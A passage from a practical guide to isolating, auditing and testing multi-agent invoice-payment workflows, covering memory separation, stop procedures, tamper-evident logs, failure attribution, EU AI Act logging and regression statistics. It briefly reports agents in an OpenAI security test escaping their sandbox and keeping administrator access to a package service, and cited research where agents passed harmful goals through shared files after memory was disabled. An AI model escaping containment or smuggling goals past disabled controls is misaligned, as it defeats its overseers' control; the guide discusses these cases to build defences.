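Separate copies of an agent can still be connected. The supplier's staff may be able to log in to both copies, and both may send their logs to the same place. The Drift breach showed that stored credentials can also create a connection.

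### Memory, caches, search indexes and logs

An agent's memory, a cache or a search index can each carry one organisation's data to another. Memory is what the system saves from one run and gives the model in a later one. A cache keeps recent answers so that a program needn't work them out again, and a search index helps an agent find similar documents.

| Store | How A's material could reach B | Precaution |
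| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The checker saves a note at A and retrieves it at B | Keep a separate memory for each organisation |
| Cache | Both have an invoice numbered 4471, and B gets the saved answer about A's | Include the organisation's name in every lookup |
| Search index | A search for similar invoices returns one of A's | Use separate indexes, or check each result's owner before the model receives it |
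| Logs | The design team copies A's trace into test cases that B also receives | Replace names, amounts and account numbers first |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search over pooled memories returned another user's entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of each result could each block this leak. The users were synthetic, so the experiments don't measure how often such leaks happen in practice.

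The survey also cites a study of agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. Some saved these goals for later agents, and when the researchers switched off the memory feature, some passed the goals on through shared files. B therefore has to separate any folder that more than one run can write to, even if it isn't labelled as memory.

### When one user's rule reaches another

Stored material can cause errors even if it contains nothing confidential and nobody is attacking the system. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which *Auditable Agents* cites on this problem, tested agents that serve several people from one shared store. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition and later uses it to answer a colleague who means the calendar year.

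Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions like this, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent completed correctly without the saved material. To try to prevent the errors, they then had a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before it was saved. The table gives the share of runs in which the saved convention changed the result.

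| Test | What the users shared | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack workspace | Conversations | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | Past questions and the code that answered them | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Past questions and the code that answered them | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on conversations, but in the hospital tests it removed the description of a convention and left the convention itself in the saved code, which the agent then reused. Many of the resulting errors were also hard to notice. In the eICU test without cleaning, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures and no answer in the other 2%.

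These rates are probably much higher than a company would see in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks that resembled them. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The study covers people who share an agent within a team or organisation, but does not test sharing between organisations.

The same problem could occur with invoices. Suppose a clerk at A tells the checker to ignore differences of less than 50 euros between an invoice and its purchase order. If A and B shared a memory, the checker could apply the same rule at B, and B could overpay by up to 49.99 euros per invoice without any warning.

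Separate memories would protect B from A's convention, but not from one that Visser introduces and the checker applies to a colleague's invoices. B should therefore keep such conventions in its local configuration, where a named person is responsible for them. Any other saved material should be labelled with its author, task and scope, following a suggestion by Yang and colleagues. The payer doesn't need memory between runs.

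### Stopping delegated work

If B discovers a problem halfway through a run, stopping the agent that caused it may not be enough. The checker may already have handed ten invoices to the payer, and other jobs may be waiting in a queue. B could stop the whole workflow in this order:

1. Block new payments from the workflow at the accounting system, because that is where the money leaves.
2. Prevent new runs from starting, including scheduled ones.
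3. Revoke every token issued for the run, including those that the agents obtained with Visser's.
4. Shut down the sandboxes and delete the waiting jobs.
5. List the payments and messages that have already gone out, so that an employee can try to recall or correct them.

B can do this only with a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the intrusion. They later found another version from the same family that had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

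Someone also has to be willing to give the order to stop. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment, and responders traced it to agents in a security test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, and they kept using it until early July.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. B could adopt a similar rule for payments, since a short delay does little harm. Any member of the accounts payable team should be able to stop the workflow, but only its owner should be able to restart it.

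### Acceptance checks

B can run the following checks before accepting the workflow, and should judge each result from its own systems' records rather than from an agent's message.

| Check | What B does | Result that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden destinations | From each sandbox, tries to reach a test website that B owns, the accounting system and the other agents' sandboxes | The network refuses every connection that the design doesn't require, and the website's log has no visits |
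| Test credentials | Uses the test login on the live accounting system | The system rejects the login, and no test payment appears |
| Planted record | With A's agreement, adds an invented supplier at A and searches for it at B | The name appears nowhere in B's answers, memory, cache, search index or logs |
| Stop command | Starts 40 test invoices and stops the run while all three agents are working | No tool call or payment follows, and no job restarts |

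The first check should include indirect routes, because a check of direct connections alone would have missed the weakness at OpenAI. For each shared service that a sandbox can reach, B should confirm that an agent cannot use the service to fetch a page from the test website.

For the second check, B should also search the test environment for live credentials. A developer may have copied one there to make a test work, and an agent could then reach the live system even though the test login fails.

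The invented supplier name should be one that no model would produce by chance. B should search for it again a day later, because some systems update their indexes and summaries overnight. Searching for a name can't show whether a rule has leaked, so A should also teach its checker the 50-euro rule. B then submits a test invoice that is 30 euros too high. If B's checker passes it, the two organisations may be sharing something that the search missed.

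The stop check needs a second look after an hour and another after someone restarts the servers, since some software automatically resumes unfinished jobs.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the isolation will hold against a capable attacker. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Its technical report warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. B should therefore repeat the checks on a schedule, even when nobody has knowingly changed the sandbox.

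## Keeping records that an auditor can use

On 3 March, organisation A's payer agent pays 14,200 euros for 40 desks. In June, the purchasing manager complains that only 20 desks arrived and doubts that anyone approved the full amount. A's auditor has to find out what happened and in what context, whether the payment broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

The auditor starts with the trace, the ordered record of an agent run's model calls, tool calls, handoffs, approvals and results. Many traces are designed for debugging and may lack what an auditor needs. A trace becomes an audit record when it is complete enough and well enough protected to show whether a rule was followed and who was responsible.

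### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* turns the auditor's questions into five dimensions, with two measures for each.

| Question | Dimension | First measure | Second measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record | Share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record | Number of steps, or amount of time, missing |
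| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can settle | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them | Average length of the chain recovered |
| Is the record trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | Level of protection against changes, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the record |

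Suppose the run for the desks contained 12 relevant actions, such as database queries, handoffs and the payment, and the log recorded nine of them. The log's action coverage is then 75%. If each of those nine actions needs six fields and the log has four of them on average, its fidelity is 67%. A log that listed every tool call but left out the arguments would have perfect coverage and very low fidelity.

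Phases matter because the same final action can follow different events. For example, the payer may first propose paying a new bank account and be refused, then propose paying the account on record and get a manager's approval. If the log starts at the second proposal, the auditor can't tell this run from one in which nothing unusual happened.

An organisation sets thresholds for seven of the ten measures, with a maximum for missing steps and a minimum for each of the other six. A run counts as auditable only if it meets all seven. The other three measures (the delay, the chain length and the verification time) describe how much work an audit takes. *Auditable Agents* gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The approver's name should be in the record of every payment above A's limit, so A could set that requirement at 100% and be more lenient about, say, failed searches.

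The preprint also has no example of a complete audit of a deployed system, and its evidence that agents are hard to audit is indirect. A scanning tool built by some of the same researchers found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, and the preprint infers from these that good records are unlikely. A later version of the tool reported 680 problems in another project, but automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices. The raw counts are therefore weak evidence of how many companies could answer A's auditor.

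### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

A requires a second person to approve payments above 10,000 euros. Suppose the log records such a payment and its amount but has no field for the approver. The auditor can't tell whether A followed the rule, because De Vries, a manager, may or may not have approved the payment.

*Auditable Agents* states this as a general result. Checking whether a rule was followed requires certain fields in the record. If one of those fields is missing from every entry that could have contained it, compliance with the rule is undecidable. For example, if the missing field is the approver, adding more entries without an approver doesn't help.

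The table shows how the answer changes for the 14,200-euro payment. Jansen is the clerk who started the run.

| What the record contains | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Payment and amount | Undecidable |
| Payment, amount, limit and approver De Vries, but not who started the run | Undecidable, because De Vries may have started it |
| All of these, with Jansen as both requester and approver | Violated |
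| All of these, with requester Jansen and an approver field that reads "none" | Violated |
| All of these, with requester Jansen and approver De Vries, who was on A's list of approvers that day | Complied |

The harness should write "none" in the approver field when nobody approved, because a blank field could also mean that the software failed to record the approver.

The formal result is stricter than an auditor needs to be. It treats the rule as undecidable whenever a required field is missing, but a payment of 1,800 euros is below the limit and complies whether or not anyone approved it. In practice, the missing approver matters only for payments above the limit, which are the ones the rule was written for.

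A can prevent the problem by comparing its rules with its record format before the workflow goes live. Each policy check comes with a list of the facts it uses, and the record needs a field for each fact. A should repeat the comparison when it adds a rule. If A decides in July to forbid payments within 48 hours of a change of bank account, it can't check March's payments against the rule unless their records already include the date of the last change.

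This works for rules that a program can check from exact facts. A rule such as "Pay only for what we ordered" requires a judgement about wording, and *Auditable Agents* leaves such rules as an open problem. For those, the record can at least keep the two documents the checker compared.

### A record layout for one action

The following entry would let A's auditor settle most of the dispute. The names and numbers are invented.

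| Field | Entry for the disputed payment | Why the auditor needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers | Entry 9 of run 2217; parent: entry 8 | Places the payment among the steps that led to it |
| Time | 3 March, 14:06:12 | Shows which rules and permissions applied |
| Person | Jansen | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | Payer; owner: head of accounts payable | Shows which agent acted and who answers for it |
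| Versions | Model, harness, prompt, policy and local configuration | Allows a comparison with runs before and after a change |
| Tool and arguments | "Create payment": supplier 5082, 14,200 euros, account ending 0417 | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Sources of data | Amount from invoice 7730; account from the supplier record; quantity from delivery note 61 | Lets the auditor trace a wrong value |
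| Policy decision | Second-person rule, limit 10,000 euros, allowed after approval | Lets the auditor repeat the check |
| Approval | De Vries, 14:02, for this supplier, amount and account | Shows who approved what |
| Result | Accounting system's confirmation 88310 | Shows that the payment went through |

The harness and the policy-check program should fill in these fields from facts they observe directly, including the person and the agent named in the delegation token. The record can also include the model's explanation of why it acted, as a claim to check. If the accounting system doesn't respond, the result should be "unknown" until someone looks up the payment.

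Many logs leave out the sources of data. *Auditable Agents* notes that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to guess which earlier steps influenced a later one. Here the sources lead to delivery note 61, which lists desks ordered and desks delivered in separate columns. The reader agent took 40 from the ordered column instead of 20 from the delivered column.

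So the payment complied with the second-person rule but was still wrong. De Vries approved it, probably without seeing the delivery note. The auditor can now recommend adding the delivered quantity to the approval request, and the design team can use the stored run as a test case.

### Shared field names and OpenTelemetry

If A's software calls a field "approver" and B's calls it "authorised_by", an auditor who covers both has to write every search twice. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the data that software reports about how it is running. It stores each operation as a span, an entry with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. Each span also carries identifiers for its trace and its parent span, so A gets the first row of the record layout without extra work.

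OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* add common names for AI operations, covering model calls, agents, events and measurements. For example, a span for a model call should take its name from the attributes "gen_ai.operation.name" and "gen_ai.request.model", according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

The conventions are still changing. The version history in a post by the database vendor Greptime (2026) includes these steps:

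- Version 1.37 replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name".
- Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP.
- Version 1.41 added a span for starting a workflow and required the tool's name in the span for a tool call.

In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release there.

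OpenTelemetry's standard for recording model calls is unfinished, and software that uses version 1.36 or earlier stays on that version by default until someone switches it to the latest experimental one. If organisation A switches and organisation B doesn't, a search for "gen_ai.provider.name" finds A's model calls but none of B's, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that B's agents had been idle. A and B should agree on one version, store its number with every entry and retest their searches when they change it.

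The conventions also don't cover the whole layout. Wang's list of things with common names includes model operations, token use, agent steps, MCP calls, content and evaluation results, but not approvals or policy decisions, so the common design should define its own names for those.

Many companies already send OpenTelemetry data to a monitoring service, but these services often keep only a sample of traces or delete them after a few weeks, so the data may be too incomplete to use as the audit record. A 10% sample is enough to measure how fast the agents respond, but it would probably have missed the run for the desks. A should send every entry about a payment to a separate store and sample only the rest.

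### Protecting the record from later changes

Suppose De Vries had not approved the payment, and an administrator added the approval in June to protect a colleague. In an ordinary database table, nothing would reveal the change. *Auditable Agents* calls this lack of protection level 0 and defines three stronger levels.

At level 1, the store is append-only, so it accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. The protection depends on the storage software and on whoever administers it.

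Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same one. This example uses invented four-character fingerprints, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
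| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Payer proposes 14,200 euros for invoice 7730 | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Approver: none | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Accounting system creates payment 88310 | b27c | 51e8 |

If the administrator changes entry 2 to "Approver: De Vries", its fingerprint changes, perhaps to 90d4. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b27c, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

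The administrator could also recalculate entry 3. The chain would then be consistent, but it would end in a new fingerprint, say c603 instead of 51e8. To detect this, somebody outside the administrator's control has to hold a copy of the old fingerprint. Every evening, A could send its latest fingerprint to its accountants. The fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the payments. The accountants could also use their copy to detect that entry 3 had been deleted, which the chain alone would not show because it remains valid when its last entries are removed.

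At level 3, a program signs entries or batches of entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. B or a court could then check A's record without trusting A's storage software. Aegis, the tool-call checker described earlier, produces records with both a hash chain and signatures. But signatures are reliable only if the private key is protected. If the key is on the server that stores the log, an intruder who takes over the server can sign false entries.

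| Protection | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Append-only storage | The storage software refused deletions and reordering | That nobody got around the software |
| Hash chain | Entries still match the fingerprints that follow them | That nobody rebuilt the whole chain, unless an outsider has a copy of a fingerprint |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this content | That the holder was honest, or that the key was safe |

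Protection has to start when the software writes the entry. If A signs its March records in June, the signatures can reveal only changes made after the signing, and the administrator's earlier addition would have a valid signature too.

### Events that never reached the record

None of these methods shows that every event was recorded. If the payer could create a payment without the logging program detecting it, the chain would show no gap. The methods also protect false entries in the same way as true ones, so if the software had recorded the wrong approver in March, the chain would have preserved the mistake.

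An organisation can reduce the risk of undetected gaps in its audit records by having the policy-check program write one entry before it sends a payment and another when it receives the result. If the program can't write the first entry, it doesn't send the payment. If the second entry is missing, the auditor knows that something went wrong after the first was written. *Auditable Agents* suggests similar markers for the start and end of each phase, because without them an auditor can't distinguish a phase that is missing from the record from one that never took place.

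An auditor can also compare the record with a source that the agents don't write to. Each evening, a program could match the payments on the bank statement with those in the record. If the bank made 287 payments and the record has 286, somebody has to find the missing one. This would also catch a payment made with a stolen login, and it adds little work because most finance departments reconcile their bank accounts anyway. It doesn't work for actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as an agent reading a confidential file, so the file store needs its own access log.

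### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even with a trustworthy record of a failed run, the auditor still has to find the step that went wrong. Researchers have tried to get language models to do this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is annotated with the agent responsible for the failure, the decisive step and the reason.

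Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, reran three methods on this benchmark.

| Method | How the model searches the log | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | Reads the whole log, then answers | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | Goes through the log until it finds the error | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly picks the half that contains the error | 44.1% | 24.0% |

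Even the best of these methods misses the decisive step about three times in four. The method that identifies the agent most accurately is the least accurate at finding the step, so an auditor who wanted both would have to combine methods.

These methods date from 2025 and are now a baseline. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists several later approaches, including some that turn the log into a graph of causes and one that uses spectrum analysis, a technique from software testing. Their scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks define the right answer differently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the labels in two large collections, which came from automated pipelines, and argues that a failure can have more than one defensible cause. If a supplier advertises a high score, A should ask which benchmark it comes from and who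 labelled the failures.

The mistake over the desks had several causes. The reader took the number from the wrong column. The checker could have asked for the delivery note but accepted the number without it. De Vries approved the payment on incomplete information because the design team had left the delivered quantity out of the approval request. A benchmark with one correct answer would probably count this as the reader's error, but the easiest fix is to add the delivered quantity to the request.

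A has an easier task than these benchmarks because its three agents pass one another a small number of fixed fields. The auditor can work backwards without a model:

1. Find the wrong fact in the final action. Here, A paid for 40 desks.
2. Look up the source of that fact in the record.
3. Compare the source with what the agent passed on. Stop at the first step where a correct input became a wrong output.
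4. List the later checks that should have caught the error, and find out why they didn't.
5. Compare the versions with those of earlier runs, in case a new model or setting caused the error.

A language model can still save time by suggesting where to start looking in a long run. Given the accuracies above, a person has to confirm its answer before anyone changes an agent or blames a colleague.

### When only the final text remains

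Sometimes an auditor has no log at all. An employee may have pasted an agent's report into an email, or another company may refuse to share its traces. For these cases, Nian and colleagues propose a way to work out from the text alone who wrote what.

Each agent receives a secret key. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. The method shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but it becomes detectable over many tokens. An auditor who has the keys moves a window along the text, calculates how well each agent's pattern fits the tokens inside it, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting agent changes. The shifts had no significant effect on accuracy in two tests of arithmetic and mathematics.

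In texts by four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models working from text without such a pattern got fewer than a third right. The best adapted version of an existing watermarking method scored only 2 to 7 percentage points below the new method.

In a separate test, Nian and colleagues used damaged copies of the Who&When logs to see whether the three search methods could identify which agent caused a failure, which is a different task from identifying who wrote a passage. The table gives the share of failures for which each method correctly identified the agent.

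| Condition of the log | Without the hidden pattern | With the hidden pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 35.2–54.3% | 33.1–54.2% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 24.5–33.5% | 35.3–37.0% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4.2% | 21.5–24.5% |

With the names removed, accuracy was between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 33.13% to 54.16% for the same methods on intact logs. The earlier 0.867 isn't comparable because it comes from an easier task. The near-zero results without the pattern are unsurprising, because logs without names contain no names to answer with. Small differences may be noise, since the step-by-step method did better on scrambled logs (37.0%) than on intact ones (33.1%).

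The method would be a poor replacement for A's records. A has to install it before the agents write anything, and it requires control over how the model picks its words, which many hosted models don't allow. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the tests didn't cover attempts to forge it. A payment's few short fields also contain too little text to carry a detectable pattern. Most importantly, the pattern can show that the checker wrote a paragraph, but not whether De Vries approved the payment. The method might help A trace an incorrect supplier report that has circulated by email for months.

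### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A complete record is sensitive. It contains prices, discounts and account numbers, and some of the account numbers are personal data because they belong to self-employed people. It also shows how long De Vries spent on each approval, which her employer could use to monitor her. The prompts in it may reveal how the supplier built its agents.

Storage is rarely the main expense. If each invoice takes 15 model calls with 80 kilobytes of text each, 300 invoices a day produce 360 megabytes, or about 90 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which is cheap to store. Protecting the records, answering requests for access and deleting them on time take more work. The records need protection because a thief who copied seven years of prompts would learn a great deal about A.

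A can keep less without losing the evidence it needs. It could keep the short entry for each action for its full retention period of seven years, and delete the complete prompts and model replies after one year. If somebody disputes a payment, A should suspend deletion for that run. A one-year limit would have been long enough for the desks but too short for a fraud discovered after two years, so the right period depends on how late disputes usually reach A.

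Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so A can store a document separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The chain then still verifies after A deletes the document. Someone could recover a short value, such as an account number, from its fingerprint by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible number and looking for a match. To prevent this, the program should combine the account number with a long random value before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that random value along with the document. *Auditable Agents* mentions techniques of this kind but doesn't establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

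A, B and the supplier should each hold different records:

| Holder | Keeps | Doesn't need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation A | Its own action records, approvals, accounting data and past local configurations | B's records |
| Organisation B | The same for its own runs | A's records |
| Supplier | Every version of the shared prompts and software, test results, and its own access logs | Customers' invoices, except for a fault that a customer has asked it to investigate |

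If the supplier wants to keep its prompts secret, it can give A a fingerprint of each version instead. In a dispute, the supplier would show the text to an independent auditor, who could confirm that the text matches the fingerprint in A's record.

Payments between A and B are harder to audit because each side holds only half of the record. They can at least put the same reference number in both halves. *Auditable Agents* lists joint audits, in which no party sees the complete record, as an unsolved problem, so for now A and B would probably have to let one auditor see both halves.

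Before it signs a contract, A can send the supplier the six questions of the "Auditability Card" in *Auditable Agents*. Five correspond to the five dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. A could then pick a payment at random and ask a colleague from outside the finance department to answer the five audit questions from the record alone. The record is incomplete if the colleague needs help from the development team.

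### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts or vehicles, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing.

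Paying supplier invoices is not on that list, so the logging duties probably don't apply to the invoice workflow. They could apply if the checker began to decide which self-employed customers could buy on credit, or if A used the traces to evaluate its clerks. In either case, A would need to classify the system again. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that some systems with a listed purpose are exempt, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026.

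For a high-risk system, two duties matter most here:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12 | The system itself must meet it, so it falls mainly on the provider that develops it | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Keeping the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

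The EU AI Act's *Article 12* prescribes exact log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of use and the people who verified a match. It allows other high-risk systems more freedom in what they log. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires banks and other financial institutions to keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

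Both duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment published on EUR-Lex does not change the wording of Articles 12 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit some requirements for Annex I products, including those in Article 12, where product law already offers equivalent protection.

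The phrase "under its control" gives A a reason to read its contract. If the supplier hosts the agents and keeps all the logs, A may have few records to retain or show an auditor. The contract should give A the right to export its records in a readable format, including after the contract ends.

Six months is a low minimum for invoices in any case, because the bookkeeping and tax laws that apply to A usually require it to keep financial records for years. Data-protection law also applies, whether or not a system is high-risk.

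A log that satisfies Article 12 may also miss the human causes of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisation chart isn't sufficient evidence that people supervise a system, and that a company needs to document who reviews the system, what that person may decide, and when and to whom a problem should be escalated. A's record already names De Vries as the approver. A dated list of who could approve which amounts, and who stood in for them during holidays, would supply most of the rest.

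## Testing before release and after every change

The design team can use A's disputed run for 40 desks as a test. After correcting the reader agent's instructions, the team can put the same delivery note through the workflow and check whether the payment now covers 20 desks. But the new instructions apply to every delivery note, and a sentence that fixes this one may make the agent misread another. The team therefore needs a regression test, which repeats many cases to check whether the changed system does worse than its baseline.

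### Building the test set

| Part of the test set | Example | Correct result | Who maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common core | A supplier sends the same invoice twice | One payment | Design team |
| Local rules | B receives its rent invoice, which has no purchase order | A payment that matches the rental contract | B |
| Past failures | A delivery note lists 40 desks ordered and 20 delivered | A payment for 20 desks | Design team, after removing names and account numbers |
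| Cases to refuse or ask about | An email tells the checker to accept a new bank account | No change, and an employee calls the supplier | Design team and B |

Teams easily forget the cases in the last row because the correct result is no payment. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) makes refusing or redirecting such requests an explicit test target. The preprint draws on experience with an assistant in clinical research software. It suggests a separate set of tests for each of six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. At B, a user might make an out-of-scope request by asking the checker whether an invoice is tax-deductible.

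As with the policy checks, B also needs ordinary invoices in the test set, to catch an agent that refers everything to an employee.

Developers seem to neglect some of these risks when they test agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, privacy, performance and similar requirements.

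A fixed test set also becomes less useful as developers adjust the instructions until its cases pass. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models by cost and risk, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and fresh cases that reflect changed conditions. For each update, B could add 50 invoices from the past month, once an employee has worked out the correct result for every one.

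### Scoring the result, the steps and the violations

Suppose B tests the workflow four times on the 6,200-euro invoice, which needs a manager's approval.

| Run | Final state of the accounting system | Steps taken | Rule violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct: 6,200 euros waiting for a manager | The checker read the purchase order | None |
| 2 | Correct | The checker never opened the purchase order | None |
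| 3 | Correct | The checker read the purchase order | The payer first tried an account that appeared only in an email, and the policy check blocked it |
| 4 | Wrong: 2,600 euros waiting for a manager | The checker read the purchase order | None |

A test of only the final state would pass the first three runs. In run 2 the checker took a shortcut and got the right result by luck, but the same shortcut would cost money on an invoice with a wrong amount. In *AI Assurance*, a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false positive" for a correct answer reached by an incorrect path.

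When B scores the steps, it should require only those that matter, such as reading the purchase order before approving. The agent can look up the supplier and the order in either sequence, so a test that required one exact sequence would fail some good runs.

B should count blocked attempts like the one in run 3 as violations, because the policy check might miss the next one. It should also report violations separately instead of averaging them with other results, because a 98% success rate looks good even if the agent paid fraudsters in the other 2% of runs.

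A database query can verify the final state exactly. If B uses a language model to grade the runs instead, the grader's mistakes distort the measured success rate. Suppose the grader correctly judges 95% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then appears to succeed 86% of the time, and a fall of 10 percentage points in its success rate appears as a fall of 9.

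### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a change reduces the workflow's success rate from 90% to 80%. A single test run can't reliably detect this, because the worse version passes 80% of the time and the better version fails 10% of the time. Five runs aren't enough either. The worse version passes all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the better version fails at least one 41% of the time.

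The number of runs B needs depends on the size of the fall and on two risks that B chooses. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has become worse and a 10% chance of missing a real fall, which gives the test a "power" of 90%. The corresponding normal distribution values are 1.645 and 1.282.

If B knows the old success rate p₀ exactly and wants to detect a fall to p₁, the usual formula is:

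n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives [(0.494 + 0.513) / 0.1]², or about 100 runs of the new version.

B rarely knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate both rates, both estimates contain chance errors, and Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives this formula for the number of runs of each version:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

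The result is 8.57 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 214 runs of each version. Smaller falls need many more:

| Fall to detect | Runs of the new version, old rate known | Runs of each version, both rates estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 80% | About 100 | About 214 |
| 90% to 85% | About 360 | About 745 |
| 98% to 96% | About 580 | About 1,240 |

B can reuse stored runs of the old version, so each update needs new runs only of the new version. With a thousand stored runs, B would need about 150 new ones to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. To detect a fall from 98% to 96%, it would need about 1,420, more than in the table, because the table assumes 1,240 runs of the old version and B has only a thousand. The stored runs are no longer a fair comparison if B has since changed the test cases or the accounting system.

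The formulas assume that the runs are independent. B would break this assumption by running ten invoices 21 times each, because the result would mostly describe those ten invoices. About 200 different invoices, each run once, would give a much better estimate for B's work as a whole. Bhardwaj adds that a model provider may reuse stored answers to identical requests or update the model during a test.

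Cost may limit how much testing B can do. At 20 cents a run, 428 runs cost about 86 dollars. Bhardwaj puts complex runs on the most capable models at 5 to 15 dollars each, so the same test would cost 2,140 to 6,420 dollars.

### AgentAssay and stopping early

Bhardwaj described AgentAssay, an open-source testing tool, in a single-author preprint in March 2026. The preprint opens with a support desk whose agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. Bhardwaj calls the scenario "not hypothetical" but names no company and gives no data, so the story is only an illustration.

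The tool returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. It calculates a range of plausible success rates from the runs so far and compares the range with a minimum. Here the minimum is 85%, and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs each time:

| Successful runs | Plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
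| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | Pass |

An "inconclusive" result is useful because it keeps a team from treating 45 successes in 50 as proof. B should run more cases before replacing the old version.

When AgentAssay compares two versions, it returns "fail" only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the user sets. If B sets that minimum at 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the measured fall will be smaller than 10 about half the time, and the tool won't return "fail". With 214 runs of each version, a minimum of 5 points would avoid this problem.

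Sequential testing saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. AgentAssay uses a method that Wald developed, the sequential probability ratio test. To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% rate at the same risks as before, it keeps a score that starts at zero:

1. Each success subtracts 0.118, and each failure adds 0.693. One failure therefore outweighs almost six successes.
2. If the score falls to −2.25, the test stops with a pass.
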